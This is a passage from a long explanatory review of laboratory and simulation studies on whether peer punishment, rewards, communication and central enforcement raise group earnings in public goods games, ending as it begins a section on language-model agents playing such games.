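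An antisocial point can still raise contributions. Suppose the group average is 12 tokens, and a player who gave 5 punishes one who gave 8. The punishment is antisocial because the target gave more than the punisher, but the target still gave less than the group average and can't tell who sent the points. Fu and Putterman found that players in this position tended to give more in the next round, by about 0.9 tokens per point in the eight least antisocial pools and 0.2 in the rest. Players who had given at least the group average tended to give less after an antisocial point. Comparing the target's contribution with the group average therefore predicts the damage better than comparing it with the punisher's contribution.

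## Which features of the setting decide whether punishment helps or harms?

The experiments described so far differ in group size, length, prices, information and participants, often all at once, so comparing them seldom shows which difference mattered. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, varied 14 features of the game together in one experiment. They recruited 7,100 people online and recorded 147,618 decisions under 360 conditions. The paper is the published version of the study that supplied the normalised efficiency scale.

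One of the 14 features was whether players could punish each other. The other 13 defined a setting, such as a group of 12 who play 20 rounds, can chat, and never learn who punished them. For each setting, the researchers planned matching games with and without the option to punish.

There are too many possible settings to test them all, so the researchers spread a first wave of settings evenly over the whole range and generally played each pair of games once. After they dropped games with technical faults or too few players, 150 complete pairs remained. This wave covered many settings but gave little information about any one of them, since a single group can do well or badly by luck. The researchers used it to look for patterns. To test those patterns, they drew 20 new settings at random for a second wave and collected 8 to 12 usable games with punishment, and as many without, for each setting.

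Players received 20 coins a round and saw what everyone contributed before deciding whether to punish. They paid for punishment out of their accumulated earnings, which started at 20 coins. A dollar was worth 300 coins, so each round's 20 coins were worth about 7 cents.

### More contributions, lower earnings

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of endowment contributed, first wave | 73% | 80% |
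| Share of endowment contributed, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Normalised efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Normalised efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The rise in contributions is statistically significant in both waves. The fall in efficiency is significant in the first wave (p = 0.005) and borderline in the second (p = 0.056).

The extra contributions alone would have raised normalised efficiency by 0.07 or 0.08. Efficiency fell instead, so punishment must have destroyed about 16 percent of the possible gain from full cooperation in the first wave and 12 percent in the second. These figures are rough because players in some games could also reward one another.

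These groups also had less to gain than most of the laboratory groups. Without punishment, the online players already contributed nearly three quarters of their coins, compared with about a quarter in Melbourne.

The scale may exaggerate the average loss. When a group of ten plays a game that multiplies contributions by 1.1, full cooperation adds only 2 coins per person per round. If each player then spends one coin on punishment at the usual effectiveness, this destroys 4 coins per person and lowers the group's score by 2. In a game that multiplies contributions by 4, the same punishment lowers the score by less than 0.07. A few groups that punish heavily in games with a low multiplier can therefore greatly lower the average.

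### How wide is the range?

The study's main result is that the effect of punishment ranged from a 43 percent improvement to a 44 percent reduction.

Because most first-wave settings had only one pair of games, Alsobay and colleagues sorted similar settings into 20 clusters and averaged within each. The 43 percent gain comes from the best of these clusters, where efficiency rose from 0.56 to 0.80. In the second wave, which had repeated games for every setting, efficiency rose by at most 29 percent, from 0.63 to 0.81. The largest fall was 44 percent in both waves, from 0.78 to 0.44 in the first and from 0.72 to 0.40 in the second.

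The best and worst of 20 noisy estimates will look more extreme than the true effects. In the worst first-wave cluster, the loss of 0.34 has a standard error of 0.22, so it could be due to chance. The gain in the best cluster is more than three times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be due to chance. Punishment lowered efficiency in 15 of the 20 clusters, though most of those losses were also too small or too noisy to be sure of.

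Still, the settings do seem to differ. Results in the second wave varied more between settings than expected by chance (p = 0.048), and by the study's estimate, about 37 percent of that variation reflects real differences. The true range is therefore likely narrower than the headline range, but it probably still includes both gains and losses.

### Predicting the effect in a new setting

If the differences between settings follow a pattern, they should be predictable. Alsobay and colleagues trained five statistical models on the first wave and tested them on the second. Each model used the features of a setting and the earnings of groups without punishment to predict the earnings of groups with punishment. For this test, the researchers measured earnings as a percentage of what full cooperation would have brought.

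The best model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors. Its inputs included every pair of features, so it could capture cases where one feature matters only in combination with another. Its R² was 0.53, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the first-wave average. Its typical error was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for always predicting the average and 7.1 for assuming punishment has no effect.

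Five hundred laypeople and 53 academics attempted the same task, and none did better than the model. The academics' average forecast had an R² of 0.02 and the laypeople's had 0.05, so expertise didn't help.

This result should not count heavily against the experts. Only six of the 53 had written papers on public goods games, and the rest were other social scientists. They worked from a description of the rules, while the model had learned from 150 pairs of games. The typical forecaster spent less than half a minute on each prediction. The best layperson almost tied with the model, and with only 20 settings to predict, a slightly different selection might have put that person ahead.

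But a decision-maker who must guess whether punishment will help a group is in much the same position as those forecasters. Their failure is a good reason to distrust confident guesses, including those based on a single well-known experiment.

The model's success was in new settings of the same game, with the same kind of participants. In MIT Sloan's press release *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), co-author Abdullah Almaatouq warns of a large gap between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling. He advises policymakers to run a similar experiment in the setting they care about.

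### What the model relied on

To find out which features the model's predictions depended on, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time across the second-wave settings and measured how much worse the predictions became. They also checked whether each feature raised or lowered the predictions.

| Feature | Range | Increase in error when shuffled | Relation to earnings with punishment |
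|---|---|---|---|
| Chat between players | Yes or no | 60% | Always favourable |
| Framing | Coins start in the private account or in the project | 18% | Depends on contribution type |
| Contribution type | Any amount, or all or nothing | Third most important | Depends on framing |
| Number of rounds | 1 to 30 | 11.5% | Favourable only with chat |
| Players see others' earnings | Yes or no | Also ranked high | Depends on other features |
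| Rewards available | Yes or no | 4.6% | Always favourable |
| MPCR | 0.06 to 0.7 | Very small | Favourable |
| Punishment effectiveness | 1 to 4 coins lost per coin spent | Close to zero | Little or none |

The remaining features were group size (2 to 20), whether players knew how many rounds they would play, whether they learned who had punished them, the price of a unit of punishment or reward, and how much a reward was worth. None of them stood out. The result for anonymity is surprising, given how much harm revenge did in the London and Rennes experiments. But players in those experiments could retaliate within the same round, while the online players had to wait for the next one.

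The effect of framing is hard to explain. Under the usual "opt-in" framing, players start with their coins and decide how many to contribute. Under "opt-out" framing, the coins start in the project and players decide how many to withdraw. The possible payoffs are identical. Punishment had better results under opt-out framing when players could contribute any amount, but worse results when they had to contribute all or nothing. Letting players see each other's earnings weakened the good effect and strengthened the bad one. Alsobay and colleagues offer no mechanism, and the finding should be replicated before anyone builds on it.

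The order of the features below chat is also uncertain. Chat came first in all five models, but the models disagreed about the rest.

### Does talk make punishment pay, or replace it?

Punishment could work better when players can talk. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can chat agree on what everyone should contribute, which leaves less room for arbitrary or vengeful punishment. Such players can also agree on who should punish and how heavily, which the contributors in the opening worked example could not do.

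But some of the 60 percent may reflect chat's effect on cooperation in general rather than its effect on punishment. The model predicts how well groups do with punishment, partly from how well the paired group did without it. In the first wave, the paired group's result came from a single game, so it was an unreliable guide to how cooperative a setting normally is. Talk makes groups more cooperative whether or not they can punish, so the model would have used chat to improve its predictions even if talk did not change how well punishment works.

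Experiments that vary both communication and punishment give a more direct answer. In *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, a 2002 working paper that led to a 2006 journal article, Bochet, Page and Putterman had students at Brown University play ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player received 10 tokens a round, the MPCR was the usual 0.4, and each token spent on punishment took 4 tokens from the target.

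Some groups talked face to face for five minutes before the first round. Others typed messages in an anonymous chat room before rounds 1, 4 and 7. A third set could only send numbers showing how much they might contribute, and a fourth could not communicate. Half the groups of each kind could punish.

| | Contribution without → with punishment | Earnings without | Earnings with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
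| No communication | 4.75 → 6.93 | 12.85 | 12.52 | −0.33 |
| Numbers only | 4.68 → 6.72 | 12.89 | 12.48 | −0.41 |
| Chat room | 8.14 → 9.59 | 14.88 | 14.93 | +0.05 |
| Face to face | 9.62 → 9.77 | 15.77 | 15.74 | −0.03 |

None of the four changes in earnings is statistically significant. But chat alone raised earnings by 2 tokens per person per round, and a single conversation raised them by 2.9, almost to the maximum of 16.

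By the accounting rule, punishment destroyed about 1.6 tokens per person per round in groups that could not communicate, 0.8 in groups that could chat and 0.1 in groups that had met. Talking lowered this cost, but groups that had met had almost nothing left to gain from punishment, and in the chat groups the cost nearly cancelled the extra contributions, which were worth about 0.9 tokens. At most, talking removed the small net loss that punishment caused in groups that could not communicate.

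Words seem to have mattered because they let players make promises. About a quarter of the relevant chat messages discussed the best strategy, and most of the others committed to it or encouraged the group. Players who could exchange only numbers sometimes announced high contributions to mislead the others.

The experiment may understate what talk and punishment can do together, because Bochet and colleagues did not allow players to threaten each other. A group can't easily replace punishment with the threat of it if players can't warn free riders.

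### When talk alone is not enough

An older experiment, *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), is more encouraging. It tested talk alone, punishment alone, and the two combined in a game that modelled overuse of a shared resource, such as a fishery or a forest. Eight players each divided their tokens between the resource and a safe alternative. The group earned the most if it invested a total of 36 tokens in the resource, but each player had a reason to invest more, which lowered everyone's returns. When punishment was allowed, players could pay a fee to fine someone who took too much.

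*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) summarises the results for groups whose members had 25 tokens each. The figures are percentages of the best attainable net yield.

| | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punishment | 21 | 21 |
| Punishment only | 37 | 9 |
| One conversation | 55 | 55 |
| Conversation before every round | 73 | 73 |
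| One conversation, then imposed punishment | 85 | 67 |
| One conversation, then a vote for punishment | 93 | 90 |

The option to punish more than halved the groups' earnings from the resource when they could not talk, but it raised their net yield from 55 to 67 percent after a single conversation. We would expect this pattern from Alsobay and colleagues' model, and it goes further than the Brown results, in which punishment added nothing.

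The games differ in how much room for improvement remained after players talked. The Brown groups that met face to face reached 96 percent of full contributions without punishment. In Ostrom's game, players broke their agreements 25 percent of the time after one conversation, so there was more for punishment to correct. When players had only 10 tokens each, and so could overuse the resource less, talking before every round alone brought them to 99 percent.

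Groups that could talk repeatedly also did slightly better than groups that talked once and then had a punishment system imposed on them, 73 percent against 67. A group that can keep talking may therefore gain little from a punishment system that someone else introduces.

The 90 percent for groups that voted for punishment is the most impressive figure but also the hardest to interpret, because these groups chose punishment for themselves. A group that can agree on how to punish might have kept its agreements anyway. These groups rarely needed to punish, because their members broke agreements only 4 percent of the time. Fees and fines took only 3 points off their yield, compared with 18 where the experimenters imposed punishment after a conversation and 28 where players could not talk.

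### How many people should punish?

Talk could also help by getting the right number of people to punish. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) designed a game in which this number matters. Groups of ten students at the University of California, Davis, played ten rounds. Each student could contribute up to 50 cents a round, and the experimenters doubled the total and shared it equally. Players wrote anonymous messages every round, and an experimenter read them aloud.

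Each player also chose whether to punish in that round. Each punisher added 10 cents to the fine for anyone who contributed less than a chosen minimum, usually the full 50 cents. Contributing 50 cents returns only 10 to the contributor, so a free rider saves 40. Four punishers are therefore needed to cancel that gain. If the free rider cares only about money, punishment by three only causes losses, because free riding is still profitable.

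Having more than four people punish a free rider can be wasteful. A single free rider costs the group 50 cents in lost gains. If eight people punish, the fine is 80 cents, so the punishment destroys more money than the free riding did.

The researchers ran series of groups in which each new group either heard advice from the previous one or included some of its members. They varied what a player paid to punish in a round. In the last three groups of each series, an average of 8.2 players punished when it was free, 4.2 when it cost 1 cent, 1.0 when it cost 2 cents and 2.6 when it cost 5 cents. At 1 cent, the groups ended up close to the number of punishers they needed. In all four series at this price, punishment became rare and then more common again over later groups.

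Groups didn't always earn the most when punishment was free. In the series with written advice, groups that paid 1 cent to punish earned more than groups that paid nothing. Baum and Richerson attribute this to groups punishing too much when it was free.

It is less clear how much the messages contributed to this. Calls to punish were only weakly related to how many people punished in the next round. The experiment also had no groups without punishment, and newly formed groups in the second set of series already contributed around 45 of their 50 cents. The experiment shows that groups can learn to coordinate punishment, but it can't show that they earned more because of it.

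Groups that can talk may find better uses for coordination than punishment. In one of Alsobay and colleagues' games, 15 players agreed over chat to spend all their coins rewarding one another. They earned so much more than they would have from full cooperation that the researchers excluded the game as an outlier.

### Long games without talk

Alsobay and colleagues found that longer games improved the results of punishment only where players could chat. The Nottingham groups gained from punishment over 50 rounds even though they could not talk, but the two findings are compatible.

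The online games lasted at most 30 rounds, and a game of random length in that range lasts about 15 on average. In Melbourne, groups that could not talk had only just broken even after 15 rounds. The model therefore had few games long enough to reach the period when punishment paid off in the laboratory, and none as long as the Nottingham game.

The online players also contributed more than the Nottingham players when neither group could punish. Much of the gain from punishment in Nottingham came from preventing a decline in contributions, so extra rounds add less to that gain if contributions hold up without punishment. However, the online average of 73 percent includes games with chat, and contributions were presumably lower in the silent games.

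The model also describes a tendency across many silent settings, including groups of up to 20 and games in which players could see who had punished them. Three people who stay together for 50 rounds with anonymous punishers may work out a common standard without talking, but this seems less likely in a group of 15. The Canadian experiment with 40 silent rounds, in which groups of four gained nothing overall, suggests that a long game isn't always enough even for small groups.

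### Why did the price of punishment matter so little?

The other apparent conflict concerns punishment effectiveness. In London, raising it from 1 to 4 turned a small loss into a large gain. Alsobay and colleagues covered the same range, but effectiveness contributed almost nothing to their model.

The paper gives two possible explanations. The mechanics of punishment may matter less than the context in which people use it, or the model may have learned patterns in effectiveness that arose by chance in the first wave and did not hold in the second. If the second is right, the result is better evidence about the model than about punishment.

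The London groups had a lot of free riding for stronger punishment to deter, while the online groups had much less. Differences due to chat could therefore easily hide differences due to price, especially with only 20 settings in the test.

A feature can also have a real effect but be of little help in prediction. If more effective punishment helps groups that punish free riders and hurts groups that punish contributors, the two effects may partly cancel across settings. The Davis experiments suggest that the price to the punisher also matters, at least for how often people punish. The London results are still the better guide for a small group that can't talk and contributes little.

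## Is punishment efficient compared with rewards and central enforcement?

Most of the experiments so far compared groups that could punish with groups that could do nothing about free riders. Real groups usually have other options, such as rewarding contributors or paying somebody to enforce the rules. Peer punishment may leave a group richer than no enforcement would, but it may still be the wrong choice if one of these options would leave the group even richer.

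Rewards need one more term in the accounting rule. If a reward costs the giver c tokens and brings the receiver g, then

change in earnings per person = (na − 1) × change in average contribution − (k + d) × average number of punishment points + (g − c) × average number of rewards.

The punishment term can only reduce earnings. The reward term is zero if a reward just moves money from one player to another, and positive if the receiver gains more than the giver pays. The two best-known experiments on rewards differ in which of these two types of reward they use.

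### Rewards that only move money

In *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (Sefton, Shupp and Walker, 2007), students at Indiana University played in fixed groups of four. Each player had 6 tokens a round, worth 10 cents each if kept. A token put in the group project paid 5 cents to every member, so each token contributed raised the group's total earnings by 10 cents.

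After ten ordinary rounds, most groups played ten more in which each player received another 6 tokens to keep or spend on the others. A token spent on punishment took 10 cents from the target (an effectiveness of 1), and a token spent on a reward gave the receiver 10 cents. Players in the remaining groups could not punish or reward and received 60 cents a round instead. Nine groups played in each condition. The table shows averages calculated by applying the accounting rule to the group data published by Sefton and colleagues.

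| Per person per round, last ten rounds | Tokens contributed | Spent on punishment | Spent on rewards | Net earnings, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither option | 2.58 | none | none | 145.8 |
| Punishment | 3.56 | 1.51 | none | 125.5 |
| Rewards | 3.57 | none | 1.16 | 155.7 |
| Both | 4.36 | 0.38 | 1.39 | 156.1 |

Punishment and rewards raised contributions by the same amount, about one token per person, worth 10 cents. Groups with rewards kept that gain, but groups with punishment destroyed 30 cents to achieve it.

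The low effectiveness makes this a hard test for punishment. However, players cut their spending on rewards from 41 percent of their extra tokens in the first round to 3 percent in the last, and by then they contributed less than players who could neither punish nor reward. A group can stop punishing once everyone believes the threat, but it has to keep paying rewards for as long as people expect them. Players who contributed far more than the rest of their group also received no more in rewards than those who contributed slightly more.

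A longer game might therefore favour punishment. Sefton and colleagues ran six extra groups for 20 rounds, three with rewards and three with punishment. By the same calculation, the groups with rewards earned 147 cents and those with punishment 144, but so few groups provide only weak evidence.

The result for groups with both options is less secure than it appears in the table. Six later groups played that version with neutral wording in place of "sanction" and "reward", and they averaged only about 129 cents. These groups contributed about half as much as the original groups even before either option was available, so the wording may not have caused the low average.

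### Rewards that create money

*Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) tested rewards that were worth more than they cost. In the experiment, 192 people played the usual four-player game for 50 rounds without being told the number of rounds. Some groups had no way to respond to members' contributions. In the others, depending on the group, players could pay 4 units to take 12 from another member, pay 4 to give another member 12, or choose between the two. Players kept the same identifying numbers and saw who had done what to them, so they could reciprocate both rewards and punishments.

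All three options kept contributions high, with no significant differences among them. But groups that could only reward earned much more than groups that could only punish. Every reward-only group earned more than every punishment-only group.

That last comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because it follows almost entirely from the payoffs. Each reward adds 8 units to the group's total. If all four players reward one another every round, each gains 24 units, on top of the 32 that full contribution to the project brings. Every group that could only reward used at least half of its chances to do so, which added an average of at least 12 units per person per round. Even if its members had contributed nothing to the project, they would have averaged at least 20 + 12 = 32 units, the most that members of a group with only punishment could average.

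| Behaviour of the whole group | Earnings per person per round |
|---|---|
| No contributions, no rewards | 20 |
| Full contributions, no rewards | 32 |
| No contributions, half of all possible rewards | 32 |
| No contributions, all possible rewards | 44 |
| Full contributions, all possible rewards | 56 |

Groups that could punish and groups that could reward did not differ significantly in earnings as a share of the maximum each group could have reached. Measuring earnings this way removes part of the reward groups' advantage, but it also assigns no value to the opportunity to exchange profitable favours.

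The extra units should be credited to rewards as a method of enforcement only to the extent that people wouldn't have rewarded each other without a common project. Neighbours may help each other move furniture whether or not anyone shirks on the shared garden. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, every group that could exchange rewards also played the public goods game, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much rewarding would have happened without the game. In one of their groups, contributions collapsed but three of the six pairs of players kept rewarding each other.

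Rewards did help sustain contributions in most groups, probably because players could withhold them. A free rider who keeps all 20 units gains 12, but loses 12 if one partner stops sending a reward. The partner saves 4 units by withholding the reward, whereas a punisher spends 4, so withholding is a much easier way to discipline someone. It may also provoke less anger. However, each withheld reward leaves the pair 8 units worse off in total.

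The fairest test of punishment in both experiments is to compare groups that can only reward with groups that can also punish, because both have the same opportunity to profit from rewards. On this test, neither experiment shows that punishment raises earnings. In Boston, groups with both options did not contribute or earn significantly more than groups with rewards alone. In Indiana, the difference in earnings was less than half a cent. Among the Boston groups with both options, those that more readily rewarded good contributors had higher contributions, while readiness to punish low contributors made no detectable difference. This pattern is only suggestive because there were just eleven such groups.

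### Which institution do people choose?

Another way to compare groups with and without sanctions is to see which one people choose. In an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006, players could move between the two. Most avoided the sanctions at first, but over time the whole population moved to the group that had them and cooperated strongly there.

This is good evidence that people come to prefer a group with sanctions to a group without them. It is weaker evidence about punishment in particular, because members of the group with sanctions could reward each other too. Migration also changes who pays the early costs, since someone who joins late can skip the rounds with the heaviest punishment and arrive when the threat costs little to maintain. Moving may be profitable for each newcomer even if the founding members never recover what they spent.

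Given the finding that peer sanctions often waste a lot of money, Fehr and Williams (2018) asked in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* whether there is a better system that people would also prefer. They let players move between groups with different ways of sanctioning and gave them a chance to agree on what counted as appropriate behaviour. Under these conditions, peer sanctions quickly raised welfare, and players rarely needed to carry out costly punishment.

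Ostrom's groups that talked and then voted for punishment also did very well, probably for a similar reason. Agreeing on a standard removes many of the disputes about who deserves punishment, and the freedom to leave separates people who would otherwise keep fighting over it. Peer punishment seems to work much better as a backup for a rule people have already agreed on than as a way for them to work out what the rule is.

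### Paying for a police force

Groups can also jointly fund an enforcer to punish for them. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) compared this with peer punishment in groups of five. A player could stay out of the game and take 40 euro cents, or join and choose whether to contribute 50 cents. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided them among those who joined.

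Under peer punishment, players first saw how many had failed to contribute, and could then pay 50 cents per free rider to take a euro from each. Under central enforcement, which the instructions called "police", players decided whether to pay a 50-cent tax before they saw the contributions. Each free rider then lost a euro for every player who had paid the tax.

Few people paid the police tax at first. A contributor who leaves the tax to others gets the same protection for free, which researchers call second-order free riding. After ten rounds, the experimenters changed the rule so that people who contributed but did not pay for punishment lost as much as free riders. In the groups with both systems, most members then paid the tax in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared.

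Free riding fell, and so did net earnings, by about a third in the groups that had only the police. The payoffs explain why.

| If all five players contribute and | Average earnings per person per round |
|---|---|
| nobody pays for enforcement | €1.05 |
| one player pays the tax, with no penalty for the others | €0.95 |
| all five pay the tax | €0.55 |

Average earnings under the new rule were about €0.51, close to the figure in the last row. By then most players were contributing and also paying for a police force that had hardly anyone to punish. A player who alone refused the tax would have saved €0.50 but lost €4 in fines, so no one had a financial reason to stop paying. Traulsen and colleagues conclude that the group gave up efficiency for stability and would have gained by going back to peer punishment.

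But this enforcer was very wasteful. When everybody joined, a player who contributed 50 cents got 31 cents back, so free riding gained a player only 19 cents. One player's tax was enough to take a euro from a free rider, which more than removed that gain, so the other four taxes were unnecessary. The researchers chose these prices to see whether people would prefer the stable system or the efficient one. A village that hires one guard and splits the bill wastes much less.

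The design also removed two of the main weaknesses of peer punishment. Players could punish only a type of behaviour, so they could not take revenge on an individual or single out the highest contributor. A central enforcer is most useful where people do both.

Whether a central enforcer raises net earnings depends on how its fixed cost compares with the earnings destroyed by the peer punishment it replaces. In the second half of the 50-round Nottingham game, punishment destroyed roughly 1 token per person per round, so an enforcer that kept contributions equally high would have to cost less than that. In Muscat, where punishment destroyed about 15 tokens per person per round, even a very expensive enforcer could have raised net earnings if it punished the right people.

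### Paying by the punishment

How a group pays its enforcers also matters. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) gave one player 20 dollars to keep or to split equally with a second. A third player, with no stake in the division, could then take money away from the first. Some of the third players received a bonus each time they punished.

In the one-off version of the game, about 58 percent of the players shared when there was no punisher, 59 percent when the punisher was unpaid, and 49 percent when the punisher was paid. The second player could therefore expect $5.84, $5.93 and $4.87 respectively.

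Punishment of innocent people does not seem to explain why sharing fell when punishers were paid. In a repeated version, paid punishers punished 72 percent of selfish decisions and 23 percent of fair ones, compared with 51 percent and 8 percent for unpaid punishers. The gap between the two rates was slightly larger with payment (49 percentage points against 43), so the financial incentive to share was, if anything, a little stronger. Sharing also fell in the first round, before the paid punishers had punished anyone.

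Alam and Rai think payment changes how people interpret punishment. In their view, if the punisher profits, the target no longer takes a fine as a sign that sharing is expected, and sharing no longer seems to offer protection. To test this, they programmed punishers that always punished selfishness and never punished sharing. Players who believed the punisher was paid still shared less, and the gap did not close over eight rounds. But paid punishers did far less harm when the rules made it impossible to punish a fair decision.

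Players did not foresee these results. When asked which conditions would earn them the most as the second player, 42.5 percent picked a paid punisher, a larger share than picked either an unpaid punisher or no punisher.

These results are about cooperation more than total earnings. When two players split 20 dollars, sharing less doesn't reduce their combined earnings. Alam and Rai repeated the basic comparison in a public goods game, where lower contributions do reduce the total, and again found less cooperation when punishers were paid. They also tested a bonus for each punishment, which resembles a ticket quota more than a salary. People have less reason to be suspicious of an enforcer who earns the same whether or not anyone breaks the rules.

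### Why more cooperation can mean less welfare

The experiments cover only a few prices and institutions. Evolutionary models cover many more, but their players are much simpler. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) models 50 players who meet in pairs for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Some always cooperate, some always defect, and some cooperate but give up 1 unit of their earnings to punish any defector they meet. Players tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally switch strategy at random.

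Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If the cooperator is a punisher, it ends with −2 and the defector gets 2 minus the damage from the punishment.

| Pair | Joint payoff |
|---|---|
| Two players who cooperate | 2 |
| Ordinary cooperator and defector | 1 |
| Two defectors | 0 |
| Punisher and defector | −damage |

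Punishing a defector therefore leaves the pair worse off than if both had defected, and the harsher the punishment, the larger the loss. If q is the share of defectors in a large population, p the share of punishers and d the damage, average earnings are

(1 − q) − q × p × (1 + d).

This again applies the accounting rule, with the gains from cooperation first and the cost of punishment second. If half the population are punishers and the damage from punishment is 1, average earnings are zero when the other half are defectors. If the damage is 5, average earnings are zero when a quarter of the population are defectors. The harsher punishment therefore has to raise cooperation from 50 to 75 percent to keep average earnings from falling.

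When Han and colleagues ran the model with damage of up to 5 units, stronger punishment usually raised cooperation but lowered welfare. In the London experiment, by contrast, the most effective punishment produced the highest earnings. This is probably because free riders react differently in the two settings. The London players could see that free riding no longer paid and change their behaviour at once, so stronger punishment was needed less often. In the model, a defector keeps defecting until it copies someone else, and random switching keeps producing new defectors, so punishment is always needed. The model is a better guide to a large population with a steady supply of newcomers who haven't learned the rules than to three people who know each other well.

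Peer rewards produced higher welfare in the model, for the same reason as in Boston. At the highest setting, a reward costs 1 unit and gives 5, so two players who reward each other end with 5 units each, compared with 1 from mutual cooperation alone.

Han and colleagues also modelled an outside institution and subtracted its spending from welfare. This makes the comparison more even, because a reward that costs the institution 1 unit and gives 1 unit adds nothing to total welfare. Rewards and fines of the same size and efficiency produced the same level of cooperation, but rewards kept welfare positive over a much wider range. Fines had to take more than 2 units from a defector for each unit spent, and the best fine was moderate. When each unit spent took 3, welfare peaked at about 80 percent cooperation, and larger fines increased cooperation but reduced welfare.

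Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* that an institution maximises welfare by spending either nothing per person or close to a single target amount that they can calculate.

Their payoff formulas also show when fines waste less than rewards. If each unit spent raises or lowers the target's payoff by e, rewards waste 1 − e per cooperator and fines waste 1 + e per defector. For the same spending per target, rewards waste less as long as the share of cooperators is below (1 + e)/2. If e is 0.7, rewards waste less up to 85 percent cooperation, and fines waste less above it. If rewards waste nothing, fines never come out ahead. This also makes sense of the fading rewards in Indiana, because a group that cooperates more has to pay more rewards and impose fewer fines.

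### Supporting peers instead of replacing them

An institution can also work through the people who already punish or reward. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each playing against four neighbours. Subsidies for players who cooperated but did not punish or reward others had little effect. Subsidies for players who did punish or reward others raised both cooperation and welfare, but only when those punishments and rewards were strong relative to their cost. Penalising these players, as a ban on vigilantes might, reduced both cooperation and welfare.

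Paying people a bonus only when they punished backfired in Alam and Rai's experiment. The simulated punishers receive their subsidy whether or not they punish, and they never punish a cooperator. The simulated players also don't consider anyone's motives. Alam and Rai found that paid punishment was far less harmful once the rules protected people who shared. An institution that wants to support peer enforcement should probably decide whom its enforcers may punish before it decides how much to pay them.

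Varying the severity of punishment may also help. In simulations reported in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025), some punishers doubled both the fine and what they paid to impose it, depending on how many group members cooperated. A basic fine of about 0.46 was enough to end the dominance of free riders when punishers doubled it in groups where at least half cooperated, compared with about 0.54 when they doubled it where fewer than half did. Harsh punishment was wasted where free riders were surrounded by other free riders, but at the edge of a cooperative area it converted some of them, and they then supported their neighbours.

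The paper's abstract presents this 15 percent saving as an advantage over uniform fines, but the figures compare the two ways of escalating with each other. They also measure the basic fine rather than welfare, and that fine doubles to 0.92 in cooperative groups. The simulated punishers never make mistakes, but in the Sydney game with unreliable records, accusations were most likely to be false in the groups that cooperated best, where this rule punishes hardest.

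### Do real communities punish like this?

Guala (2012) argues that small communities seldom rely on costly punishment by individuals, an objection that applies to the whole comparison. He says they keep order with sanctions that place little burden on the punisher, that start small and grow with repeated offences, or that the group imposes together. Alam and Rai likewise cite recent research finding that outsiders seldom punish wrongdoers in everyday life, and especially seldom did so before modern states emerged.

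Gächter replies that when the threat of punishment works, there is little punishment to observe. This fits the late rounds of the Nottingham game, but it fits the rest of the evidence less well. Groups that rely on individual punishment usually go through a costly period of it first, and newcomers, mistakes and feuds can start another. If villages depended on individual punishment, field researchers should see such periods at least occasionally.

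The two positions are easier to reconcile if small sanctions work because larger ones can follow. In the usual four-player game, suppose a scolding costs the scolder the equivalent of 0.1 tokens and hurts the target as much as losing 0.5. The scolding recovers its cost to the group if it brings in one extra contributed token, whereas an ordinary punishment point must bring in 6.7. But someone who gains 12 tokens a round by free riding has no financial reason to stop over a loss of 0.5. In the Canadian experiment, where no further sanction ever followed expressed disapproval, the disapproval lost its effect. A community that starts with scolding and escalates to exclusion can correct most people at little cost in tokens and use the more expensive sanctions only on the few who ignore the scolding.

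Collective sanctions address other weaknesses of individual punishment. In the opening example, the three contributors bought nine punishment points when five would have been enough, and a group that decides together can avoid that excess. The target has no single person to take revenge on, and a member who wants to punish a high contributor has to persuade the others first. Most of the experiments gave players none of these tools. The losses they recorded are therefore a fair measure of how much uncoordinated individual punishment reduces earnings, but they probably overstate the losses from enforcement in a community that has had time to organise it.

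## What happens to group earnings when AI agents can punish one another?

When researchers replace human players with AI agents, the agents usually have no organised way to enforce a rule either. Most run on large language models, which are trained to produce text. Each agent receives a written prompt containing the rules and the results of earlier rounds, and replies with the number of tokens it will contribute or spend on punishment.

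Studies of AI agents that can punish one another mostly report contributions, so estimating the net effect on earnings often requires the accounting rule. Where the data allow an estimate, punishment mostly lowered net earnings when agents had no instructions on how to use it. The clearest gain came from agents whose prompt told them to contribute everything.

### High contributions, low earnings

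*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which players could move between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. Each contributed token raised the group's total earnings by 0.6 tokens, as in the usual game. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 extra tokens to punish or reward the others. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the receiver 1.

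Without punishment, each agent earns 40 tokens per round if everyone free rides and 52 if everyone cooperates fully. These figures assume that all agents receive the 20 extra tokens, whichever group they join. The paper says that only agents in the group with sanctions receive them, but its results don't fit that rule. Agents running on o1-mini chose that group only 28 percent of the time and earned 39.83 tokens per round, when under the rules as described they could have averaged at most about 29.

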